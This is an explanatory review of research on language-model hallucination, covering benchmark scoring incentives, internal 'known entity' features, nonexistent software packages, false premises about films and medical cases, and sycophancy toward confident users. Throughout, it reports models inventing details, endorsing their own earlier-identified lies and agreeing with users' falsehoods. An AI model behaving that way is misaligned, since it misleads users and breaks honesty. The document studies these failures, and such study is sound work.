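A penalty of one point sets the threshold at 50%, three points at 75%, and nine points at 90%. The appropriate penalty depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for an elevator. They therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

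"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's marking instructions could give "I don't know" only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

They then tested how scoring affects the case for a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise abstains. In February 2026, four models from different developers answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA with and without this safeguard. The figures for wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

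| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some correct ones for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. If scoring deducted one point for each error, the check would improve all four scores, and Gemini's would rise from 43 to 52.

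### How far the explanation goes

The theorem's floor applies to calibrated models that have only been through pretraining. GPT-5.5 had been through much more training, so the theorem does not support the claim by Live in the Future, a website that covered the *Nature* paper alongside the model's release, that its high hallucination rate was "structurally inevitable". Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an unintended result of training and evaluation, and deny that it is an inherent defect of language models.

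The version of the theorem that covers prompts also makes the unrealistic assumption that the training data consist of model dialogues, with prompts drawn from the same distribution as users' later prompts. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. They cite later experiments by other researchers that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, single mentions and calibration.

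The claim about incentives has less direct support. Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The later experiment with the consistency check shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting the check. It doesn't show that developers have chosen their models based on accuracy scores, and there is some evidence against this. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, o4-mini, and Anthropic reports a net score for factual questions, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy scores probably do push developers towards models that guess, but developers clearly care about other things too.

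Kalai and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. People rarely state a penalty for errors when they ask a question, so tests that leave it out are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining also ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912", which may be more useful than a bare guess or a refusal.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

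The theory treats a model as a set of probabilities and doesn't address whether anything inside it distinguishes a remembered answer from a guess. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of that distinction inside small models whose weights are public, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

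They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity at each word into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For all four kinds of subject, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One "unknown" feature was active on both a misspelled person's name, "Michael Joordan", and the title of a film that doesn't exist, "20 Angry Men".

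To test whether these features affect a model's behavior, Ferrando and colleagues altered them while the chat version of the smallest Gemma model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and removing that feature from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature changed the overall rate only slightly, but it could make the model invent an answer. For example, it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, after the unaltered model had declined the same question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous player.

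The features also affected recall. Later parts of the network normally fetch facts associated with a name and pass them on to the answer. When the "unknown" feature was strengthened, these parts gave less weight to the name, even if it was a known one. Strengthening this feature therefore makes the model more likely to decline and also makes facts harder to retrieve.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up study, summarizes the finding as features for known entities suppressing a default refusal. The refusal features, which lead the model to say it can't answer, are active for practically any question in a conversation format. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and answers inhibit the refusal features, and the model replies "Basketball".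 Michael Batkin, an unknown name, doesn't activate the inhibiting features, so the model apologizes that it has no record of him.

The researchers tested this by intervening on the features. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened them during the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave a word that suggested uncertainty. But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and most of the effects required very strong interventions. This mechanism is therefore probably only part of what makes the model decline.

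The format of the prompt also matters. When the prompt had no conversation markers, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The natural way to finish the sentence was with the name of a sport, and the default refusal, which the model learned for its role as an assistant, did not apply.

Recognizing a person's name can lead a model to invent an answer about that person when it doesn't know the correct one. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known" features, although the model evidently couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to name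 a paper by Karpathy.

The follow-up study found something similar in Arabic, where Gemma 2 confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The researchers could still steer the model's response with features for known entities, even though the model had the location wrong. These features seem to track whether the model associates anything with a name, even if the association is wrong or irrelevant to the question.

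Other internal signals are closer to what a user would want, but they are far from perfect. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma chat model that was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and helped to predict wrong answers before the model gave them. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the feature ranks them in the right order about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Asking the model is less informative, because it leaned towards "Yes" when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown film or player.

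### Three routes for a prompt

These findings suggest a simple way to break down the hallucination rate. Say that a question has support if the prompt or the training data contain what is needed to answer it. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{hallucination}) ={}& P(\text{no support}) \times P(\text{answer} \mid \text{no support}) \\
&+ P(\text{support}) \times P(\text{unsupported answer} \mid \text{support}).
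\end{aligned}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the questions have no support, the model answers half of those anyway, and it gives an unsupported answer to 5% of the remaining questions. The hallucination rate is then $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05$, or 14%. A prompt can raise this rate by increasing any of the three numbers.

| Change | No support | Answers without support | Unsupported answers despite support | Hallucination rate |
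| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| Asking beyond what the model knows | 33.3% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Discouraging abstention | 20% | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Disturbing recall | 20% | 50% | 12.5% | 20% |

A prompt can increase hallucination in three ways. First, it can ask about an obscure person or a product that doesn't exist. The model may be as reliable as before, but it faces more questions that it should decline to answer. Second, the prompt can leave no room for "I don't know", for example by demanding a best guess. Third, its wording or distracting material can lead the model to give a different answer even when it has the information it needs.

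All three changes produce the same 20%. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure the rate separately on questions the model can answer and those it can't. In practice, questions don't divide cleanly into these two groups, because a fact that appears once in the training data has weaker support than one that appears thousands of times. A single prompt can also make more than one of the changes. The question about Karpathy's papers required something the model couldn't recall, and the familiar name also made the model less likely to decline.

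The second route can have a very large effect. In the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. They then added an instruction to guess if unsure, since only correct answers earned credit. Correct answers rose to 21.8%, and wrong ones to 76.7%. If the answers it was already giving stayed about the same, only around 9% of the additional answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. The model had mostly been declining questions it would have answered wrongly, and the instruction led it to answer nearly all of them.

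The experiment doesn't isolate the second route perfectly, because some of those questions probably had support in the training data and SimpleQA counts factual errors. But it does show that how often a model abstains can depend heavily on the prompt, even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

### How often current models hallucinate

The effect of a prompt also depends on how often a model hallucinates to begin with, which differs greatly between current models. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, so it gave wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all the questions. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% right, a record at the time, but Live in the Future reports a hallucination rate of nearly 90%, which means it gave wrong answers to more than a third of all the questions.

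Anthropic's models fall somewhere in between. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model answered 60.1% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly without web access and was unsure about 12.9%. It answered the remaining 27% incorrectly, for a net score (correct minus incorrect) of about 33. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the newer model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on such questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but within the margin of error.

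These tests use hard questions and usually rule out web searches, so the rates are much higher than in everyday use. For prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports OpenAI's finding that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The same report gives rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, whereas OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-5 gave 4.5% and 4.8%. The rate for claims fell and the rate for responses rose for what is nominally the same model, so the prompts or the method of judging had presumably changed. It is therefore not safe to compare an experiment in one report with a baseline from another.

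Published rates may also make a model look better than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the evaluation scores were the highest the model achieved at any effort setting, which controls how much it reasons. Forlini reports that the Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy said companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. Someone using the model at its default setting may therefore see more errors than the published scores suggest.

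In an experiment on prompts, the most important part of the baseline may be how often the model abstains. The instruction to guess nearly quadrupled GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but raised o4-mini's only from 76.8% to 79.3%, because o4-mini already guessed nearly every time. Testing only o4-mini would have made the instruction look almost harmless.

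## Prompts that ask about things that do not exist

A request can contain a false premise, such as the assumption that a software package exists when it does not. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models how to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that nobody has published. Sixteen of them treated the package as real. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip.

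When a prompt asks about something that doesn't exist, any details the model gives about it must be invented. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses a test of 100 orthodontics questions, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist, and counts any substantive elaboration on it as unsupported.

The hallucination rate on these prompts mostly measures how rarely a model abstains. To test whether a false premise can also override correct information a model has learned, researchers have to use subjects on which the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Two of the experiments below do this.

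### From a name to an invented answer

The process starts with a prompt that assumes something exists and usually describes it. For example, the request for dotenv-vault-lite includes the package's name, its purpose and the public registry where it is supposedly found (npm).

The name also resembles those of real packages. One called dotenv does the same job, and "-lite" is a common ending. These familiar parts may suppress a model's default refusal. Known names had this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although those experiments used the names of people.

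When a prompt asks for help with a package that doesn't exist, the model continues the text much as it would for a real one. In the training data, requests for help with a package are usually followed by instructions and seldom by a statement that the package doesn't exist. Once the model has written an installation command, it is even less likely to say that the package doesn't exist, because that would contradict what it has already written.

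Invented answers can be convincing because much of their content is true of something else. The details in DeepSeek's sample code fit the name. The code has settings for a file path, an encoding and debugging, and the real dotenv has all three. Some inventions draw on much more specific knowledge. In *What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?*, Dutta, Datta and colleagues (2025) asked Grok 4 about a reference to Hitler in the Bollywood film *Rockstar*, which contains none. Grok produced a line of Hindi dialogue about how "they" failed Hitler in painting and he painted the world with blood. Hitler did fail the entrance exam for Vienna's art academy twice.

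### Coding requests that nobody can satisfy

Dasu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on code. They define a code hallucination as code that introduces something that doesn't exist or makes a claim that can't be true. They count an error as an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what the code relies on. By this definition, a wrong boundary in a sorting program is a bug, while importing a nonexistent module is a hallucination.

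They wrote 270 requests by hand, covering six programming languages and 24 categories in three families:

- Theoretical impossibilities, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory, or meeting two contradictory requirements.
- Plausible things that don't exist, including packages, compiler flags and protocols.
- Misspelled package names, packages from the wrong language, classic problems with a twist, and open tasks that might tempt a model to invent something.

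Each request comes with a one-sentence note on why nobody can satisfy it as written. There are also 91 solvable controls, so that a model can't look perfect by refusing everything. Each control differs from an impossible request by a small edit, such as a real package in place of an invented one.

The 17 models have between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights. Each answered every prompt once, giving 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the note and judged nearly all the responses. Responses that corrected a misspelled name counted as correct. Under a fairly strict rule, a response counted as a hallucination if it warned that a package might not exist but still wrote code for it.

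To check the judge, one of the researchers labeled 138 responses without seeing its verdicts, then re-examined every disagreement. The final labels matched the judge's on 94% of responses. This figure may be slightly too high, since the judge's verdicts could have swayed the researcher during the re-examination. Dasu and colleagues also acknowledge that the note could bias the judge towards the expected verdict. Still, checking whether a response uses a package takes little skill once the judge has been told that the package is fictional.

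On the impossible requests, 54% of responses were hallucinations and 31% were refusals. The other 15% gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelling. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023. On the solvable controls, the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses, so general caution doesn't explain their refusals of the impossible requests. They hallucinated on 5% of the controls, and models that hallucinated more on the controls also tended to hallucinate more on the impossible requests (a correlation of 0.64).

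About two-thirds of hallucinations came with no warning. In another 19%, the model expressed doubt but wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different problem without saying so. These shares are rough, because the judge and the researcher agreed on only 67% of the labels. A lack of information can't fully explain the hedged responses, since the model had already written that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. Hedged responses made up 4% of hallucinations for the two oldest models and 29% for the three with the lowest hallucination rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to raise a problem before they learn to act on it.

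### Ordinary names and visible flaws

Models hallucinated on 14% of requests with a misspelled package name, compared with 94% for nonexistent npm packages and 87% for nonexistent Rust packages. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that look suspicious but comply with ones that look ordinary, even when the task is impossible.

Misspelled package names are not the best evidence for this. Each corresponds to a real package, and the model may write the correct name simply because it is far more probable, without detecting an error. The right response is also working code, which models produce readily, whereas with an invented package the model has to decline or propose something else.

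Theoretical impossibilities make a better comparison, because the model should refuse those too. Models hallucinated on 42% of requests that involved impossible efficiency claims, the limits of machine learning or security myths. These tasks are more thoroughly impossible than using dotenv-vault-lite, since someone could publish a package with that name, as attackers have done with other names that models invented. The difference probably comes from the training data. Many textbooks explain why an algorithm can't beat a proven limit, but no document states that dotenv-vault-lite doesn't exist. To rule the package out, a model would need to have learned the list of real packages and be confident that the list was complete.

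The results also differed by programming language, with models accepting nonexistent Python packages in 63% of responses and nonexistent Java interfaces in 33%. The rate for npm may be so high because it hosts millions of packages with loosely assembled names, so almost any combination of familiar words looks possible.

### Larger models

Larger models hallucinated only slightly less than smaller ones on the impossible requests. They retain more facts, so they should do better if recognizing an invented name depends on knowing the real ones. The table gives the hallucination rates.

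| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible nonexistent things | npm and Rust packages only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and above | 32% | 61% | 85% |

For theoretical impossibilities, the correlation between model size and hallucination rate was −0.71. For plausible nonexistent things it was −0.47, just short of statistical significance. These correlations don't fully isolate the effect of size, because the researchers ran models up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form and larger ones at full precision, and because newer models tend to be larger.

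OpenAI's two gpt-oss models are a closer comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theory (26% against 30%) and about as often on plausible nonexistent things (80% against 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

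MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a rate of 31% on plausible nonexistent things. It reasons at great length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 prompts, including eight solvable controls, it reached its output limit before giving an answer. With a limit eight times as long, it finished 23 of the 28. But long reasoning doesn't guarantee refusal. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, another reasoning model, hallucinated on 68% of impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which is the same size and doesn't reason first.

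All 17 models are open-weight, and the strongest commercial models may do better. But their training data also lacks packages released after training ends, so checking package names against the registry is more dependable than using a larger model.

### Does the framing matter?

Dasu and colleagues wrapped each request in one of ten frames, such as "I'm learning Python and want to" or "My tech lead asked me to". The hallucination rate was highest when the code was for internal documentation (0.64) or for modernizing a service (0.63), and lowest for learners (0.43) and people with a "quick question" (0.44). Requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead fell in between. The researchers propose that models are more compliant when a task sounds like approved, routine work than when it sounds like an open question. This would fit the way models continue text, since people rarely write in internal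 documentation that its subject doesn't exist, but often correct misunderstandings when they reply to beginners.

However, each request appeared in only one frame, so some of the gap between the documentation frame (23 requests) and the learner frame (32 requests) may reflect harder requests. A systematic bias is unlikely because a computer assigned the frames in an effectively random way, and the ordering of the frames stayed the same after adjusting for the category of request. With so few requests per frame, though, chance could still account for some of the gap.

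The published margins of error imply a standard error of about 5 points for each frame. If framing had no effect, ten such estimates would typically still differ by about 17 points from highest to lowest, compared with the observed gap of 21. Dasu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points for the gap between the documentation frame and the two question frames, but that calculation doesn't account for these being the extremes among ten.

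The data therefore suggest that framing matters, but they don't establish by how much, and they can't show how the result for a particular request would change in a different frame. Measuring that would require putting all 270 requests in all ten frames, or 2,700 prompts per model.

### The request and the model

At least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated on 33 of the 270 prompts, while none did on 10 prompts. Dasu and colleagues report that differences between prompts explain 34% of the variance in outcomes and differences between models explain 15%.

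To see what these figures mean, let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if model $j$ hallucinated on request $i$ and 0 if it didn't. The prompt's share is the variance of the average outcome for each request, divided by the variance of all the outcomes:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i(\bar{y}_{i})}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} = 0.34.$$

The model's share uses each model's average instead. With an overall rate of 54%, the variance of the outcomes is $0.54 \times 0.46$, or about 0.25. The shares correspond to a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points between requests and 19 points between models. About half of the variance remains, because particular models fail on particular requests for reasons that neither average captures. The prompt's share is a little too high, because each request has only 17 outcomes and chance alone would produce a share of about 5%.

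The 34% attributed to the prompt covers the whole request, including whether it concerns a misspelled package or an invented one, so it doesn't show that wording matters twice as much as the choice of model. Wording alone appears to matter far less. The differences between the ten frames account for only about 2% of the variance, and part of that is chance. The prompt's share would have been smaller in a benchmark with a narrower range of requests.

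### Accepting a falsehood the model can identify

In the coding requests, models usually had no information that contradicted the premise. Dutta and colleagues studied false premises about famous films and novels, on which models have plenty of information. One of the researchers wrote in Stuff (2026) that the idea came from a conversation in which ChatGPT described a scene in *Good Will Hunting* with a reference to Hitler. The film has no such scene, but films mention Hitler often enough to make one plausible.

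The researchers repeated the conversation for 1,000 popular films. After some talk about the film, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and then insisted that the reference was explicit. A search of scripts and subtitles found Hitler's name in 11.6% of the films. GPT-5 confirmed a reference in 67.9% and Claude Opus 4 in 9.2%.

Claude's low figure doesn't mean that it knew which films mention Hitler. It confirmed only about 30% of the real references, compared with 89% for GPT-5. From the published figures, GPT-5 also confirmed a reference in about 65% of the films that had none, and Claude in about 7%. Claude was better at telling the two groups apart, but it was also much more reluctant to confirm anything. (The search can't find purely visual references, so a few of the apparent errors may be correct.)

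The main test, HAUNT, has three steps. A model first writes two true statements and two lies about each film or novel. It then receives the statements without labels and marks each as true or false, or says it doesn't know. Finally, in a new conversation, the user presents the model's own lies as two favourite scenes. A reply counts as a hallucination if the model agrees that an invented scene is in the work. Another model, Mistral Large, judged the replies and agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100, with an F1 score of 0.93 (a measure that combines precision and recall).

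The table gives the results for films. The middle column excludes "I don't know" answers.

| Model | Confirmed a Hitler reference | Classified its own statements correctly | Accepted its own lies in conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.2% | 93.4% | Very few |
| Grok 4 | 39.3% | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 67.9% | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.7% | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 77.3% | 91.7% | 64.6% |

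Gemini classified its own statements about as well as Claude did, yet it accepted well over half of its lies when a user presupposed them. In most of these failures, the model had correctly marked the lie as false in the second step. DeepSeek, for example, praised a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* of Red trying to escape in a laundry truck, which it had itself made up as a lie. These errors differ from the invented packages because the model could identify the falsehood, and the way the user introduced it changed the answer.

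GPT-5 was much more resistant to a false premise when it had learned facts that contradicted it. A lie about a main character usually contradicts the plot, which GPT-5 had learned, but almost any film could mention Hitler in passing without the model having learned of it. Models also resisted false premises in a smaller trial with 162 of the most cited research papers, which the models had learned well.

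HAUNT has no external answer key, so a model may occasionally have written a true statement by mistake, labeled it a lie and then correctly accepted it. The test also combines a false premise with a user's stated preference, which is separate from the effect of a user's confidence. The five models date from 2025. Dutta, Dutta and colleagues (2026) added six open models in a later version, and these performed considerably worse.

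### Invented details in medical cases

A false premise can also be a small detail in a longer prompt. In a study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 short patient cases written by physicians, each containing one invented disease, test or clinical sign. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that the models hallucinated in 50% to 82.7% of cases under default settings.

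A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It didn't count if the model expressed uncertainty, questioned the detail or avoided mentioning it. This is more lenient than the coding test, where a warning followed by code still counted as a hallucination. In an example from HealthDay, a chatbot described the fictional "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Those are typical symptoms of meningitis, so the description sounds reasonable.

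The researchers then ran the cases again with one extra line in the prompt. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the announcement from the researchers' institution, describes the line as a reminder that the information provided might be inaccurate. The average hallucination rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%. Because the cases stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence that wording matters than the comparison of frames in the coding study. The reminder added no medical knowledge, so it must have changed how readily the models went along with the invented detail.

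However, every case contained an invented detail, so the figures don't show whether the reminder would also make a model doubt real diseases. Solvable controls like those in the coding test would have measured this.

Lowering the temperature in a third version of the test had no real effect. This makes sense if the most probable continuation already presents the disease as real, because less randomness then only makes that continuation more likely. Fan and colleagues found much the same on their benchmark of long answers with citations, where Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at a temperature of 1.

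Models may be less likely to accept other kinds of medical falsehood. ConsultantLive describes a larger study by some of the same researchers that tested models with altered hospital records, health myths from social media and short cases containing misleading claims. Models accepted the false information in 31.7% of 158,000 prompts. One possible reason is that many health myths, unlike invented syndromes, have published rebuttals, but the studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

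### A causal test inside the model

These experiments show how models respond to a false premise, but not which parts of the network are responsible. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, using three models of about 7 billion parameters that accept both images and text. They first asked the model how many objects were in each picture and kept only the pictures whose objects it counted correctly. Then they overstated the number, for example by asking the model to describe the four waterlilies in a picture of three. They classified a description as a hallucination if it used the false number without correcting it.

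When a picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but adopted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they adopted the false number in up to 80% or 90% of cases, and one response described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less certain of their counts for larger groups, even though they had counted correctly. Two of the three models were moderately more likely to adopt the false number when they were less certain about a picture.

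The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that passes information from one part of the input to another. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and selected the heads that, when disabled, most often led the model to give the true count again. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table shows the share of responses that repeated the false number.

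| Model | Unaltered | Random heads disabled | Selected heads disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% |

After the change, each model gave the true number in at least 70% of responses, and its ordinary counting was about as good as before or better. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on counting, so a second test with false colours is more demanding. Disabling the same heads reduced acceptance of false colours from 99% to 5% of responses in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. This is good evidence that these heads help cause the error by carrying the false detail from the prompt into the answer.

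Text-only models may have similar heads. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use different image components but the same underlying language model, and they share five of their ten most influential heads, including the top two. Rudman and colleagues infer that the copying comes mainly from the language model.

The result carries over best to cases like HAUNT, where the model has learned something that contradicts the premise. It is less relevant to invented packages. In the counting task, the picture contains the correct answer, so repeating the false number is an intrinsic hallucination, and disabling the heads lets the model use the picture instead. No correct description of dotenv-vault-lite exists, so a model that stopped copying the name would still have to abstain. The researchers did not test text-only models or larger ones.

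### Invented things and obscure ones

If a familiar-looking name leads a model to answer, a completely unfamiliar one should be less of a problem. Fan and colleagues tested this in a side experiment with 350 short questions. In two of the five subject areas, art and research, they compared invented items with real but obscure ones. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The questions about both used the same templates, so a model might have to give the dimensions of a real painting called *Surface 6*, or name the gallery that represents the invented work *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*.

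Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure ones. This is surprising because an answer about a real item could be right, while any answer about an invented one is a hallucination. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to encourage a guess but too few to supply the answer. An invented item usually leaves none. The weak "known" signal for Andrej Karpathy's papers, described earlier, is consistent with this.

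This doesn't necessarily conflict with the coding results, where models accepted 94% of the invented npm packages, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Dasu and colleagues compared invented packages with real ones that a model could use, and didn't test obscure ones. Invented things could well be harder for models than well-known things but easier than obscure ones.

The names also differ in how closely they are tied to real things. An invented painting by an invented artist has little connection to anything real, whereas dotenv-vault-lite contains the name of a popular package. This would also fit the HalluLens results, where models accepted recombined names more often than made-up businesses, events and products. Parts of a name can evidently appear in a model's training data even if the thing itself does not.

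The type of request probably matters too. A gallery's name or a paper's identification number is a single fact, and it is fairly obvious when the model doesn't have it. Sample code is easier to improvise because packages with the same purpose work in similar ways. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more on these short questions than in long answers. They also tested recent commercial models alongside open ones, while the coding study included small models from 2023. Results varied even among recent models. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

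These two studies don't show which of the differences matters most. A better test would ask the same models about well-known, obscure and invented packages, requesting both a single fact, such as the year of release, and working code for each.

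## Confident tone, pressure and demands for short answers

A user's tone can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. The HAUNT experiments combined a false premise with a user's enthusiasm for it, so to isolate the effect of tone, researchers have to keep the claim fixed and vary only how the user states it.

A prompt's wording might discourage a model from abstaining because a confident user invites agreement, a command implies that an answer exists, or a length limit leaves no room to correct a premise. Researchers have measured how models respond to each kind of wording, but these explanations are still mostly conjecture.

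The broadest test comes from Giskard, a company that evaluates AI systems. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 leading non-reasoning models of the time in English, French and Spanish. Three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) labeled the written answers by majority vote. All three were also among the models tested, but no judge could decide a verdict alone. The researchers hand-checked about 300 verdicts from the tone and brevity tests and agreed with 95% of them.

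### Confident users

To test the effect of tone, Le Jeune and colleagues collected pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, urban legends and other popular falsehoods, mostly from Wikipedia. They gave the models 580 prompts containing these claims, written with three levels of confidence. An unsure user asks "Could it be true that" followed by the claim, a confident user says that many people seem to agree with it, and a very confident user says "I firmly believe that" before stating it. A model passed if it rejected the claim, expressed uncertainty or declined to discuss it.

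More confident wording significantly lowered the pass rate for 10 of the 17 models, by up to 15%. With 17 separate comparisons, a few could look significant by chance, so the researchers used a correction that ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ of them, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{17} \times 0.05.$$

On average, this keeps false positives to about 5% of the accepted results, so probably at most one of the ten is spurious.

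The seven null results are weaker evidence because only 227 of the prompts had an unsure tone. If a model passed about 80% of the time, the test would usually have missed a true gap of 5 points between unsure and confident prompts. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the seven, came fairly close to the threshold. The three Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick showed much less sign of an effect.

A failure on this test is a factual error but usually not an extrinsic hallucination. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's account of the results for general readers, shows a model endorsing an urban legend about the Phil Collins song "In the Air Tonight". The model could have learned that legend from its training data. The test therefore shows that a confident tone makes models less likely to contradict a falsehood, but not that it makes them invent more.

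The prompts differ in more than confidence. In all four English templates for the unsure user, the user asks for the model's opinion. Most of the very confident templates contain no question, and some cite an authority, such as a very smart teacher or friends who are research scientists. If someone says they have read a lot about a subject and find it cool, a chatty reply is more natural than a fact-check. Some of the drop may therefore come from the missing question or the cited authority. A cleaner test would end every prompt with the same question, "Is this true?"

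Agreeing with what the user appears to believe is called sycophancy. Dora suggests it could be a byproduct of preference training, since people may reward answers that agree with them. This is plausible, but Phare didn't test it, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. A later round of tests, described in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), provides some indirect evidence. A model's rating on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, had almost no relation to how well it resisted misinformation. Berenstein proposes that voters prefer models that don't contradict them, though other differences between models could produce the same pattern.

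### Instructions to be brief

The test of brevity used questions based on satirical articles and joke posts. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the French party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri, citing a nonexistent confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni codenamed "Colère" (rage).

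Le Jeune and colleagues gave each model 876 such prompts. About half had a neutral system prompt or none, and the rest had one asking for a short answer, for example "in a few words". Asking for brevity significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%.

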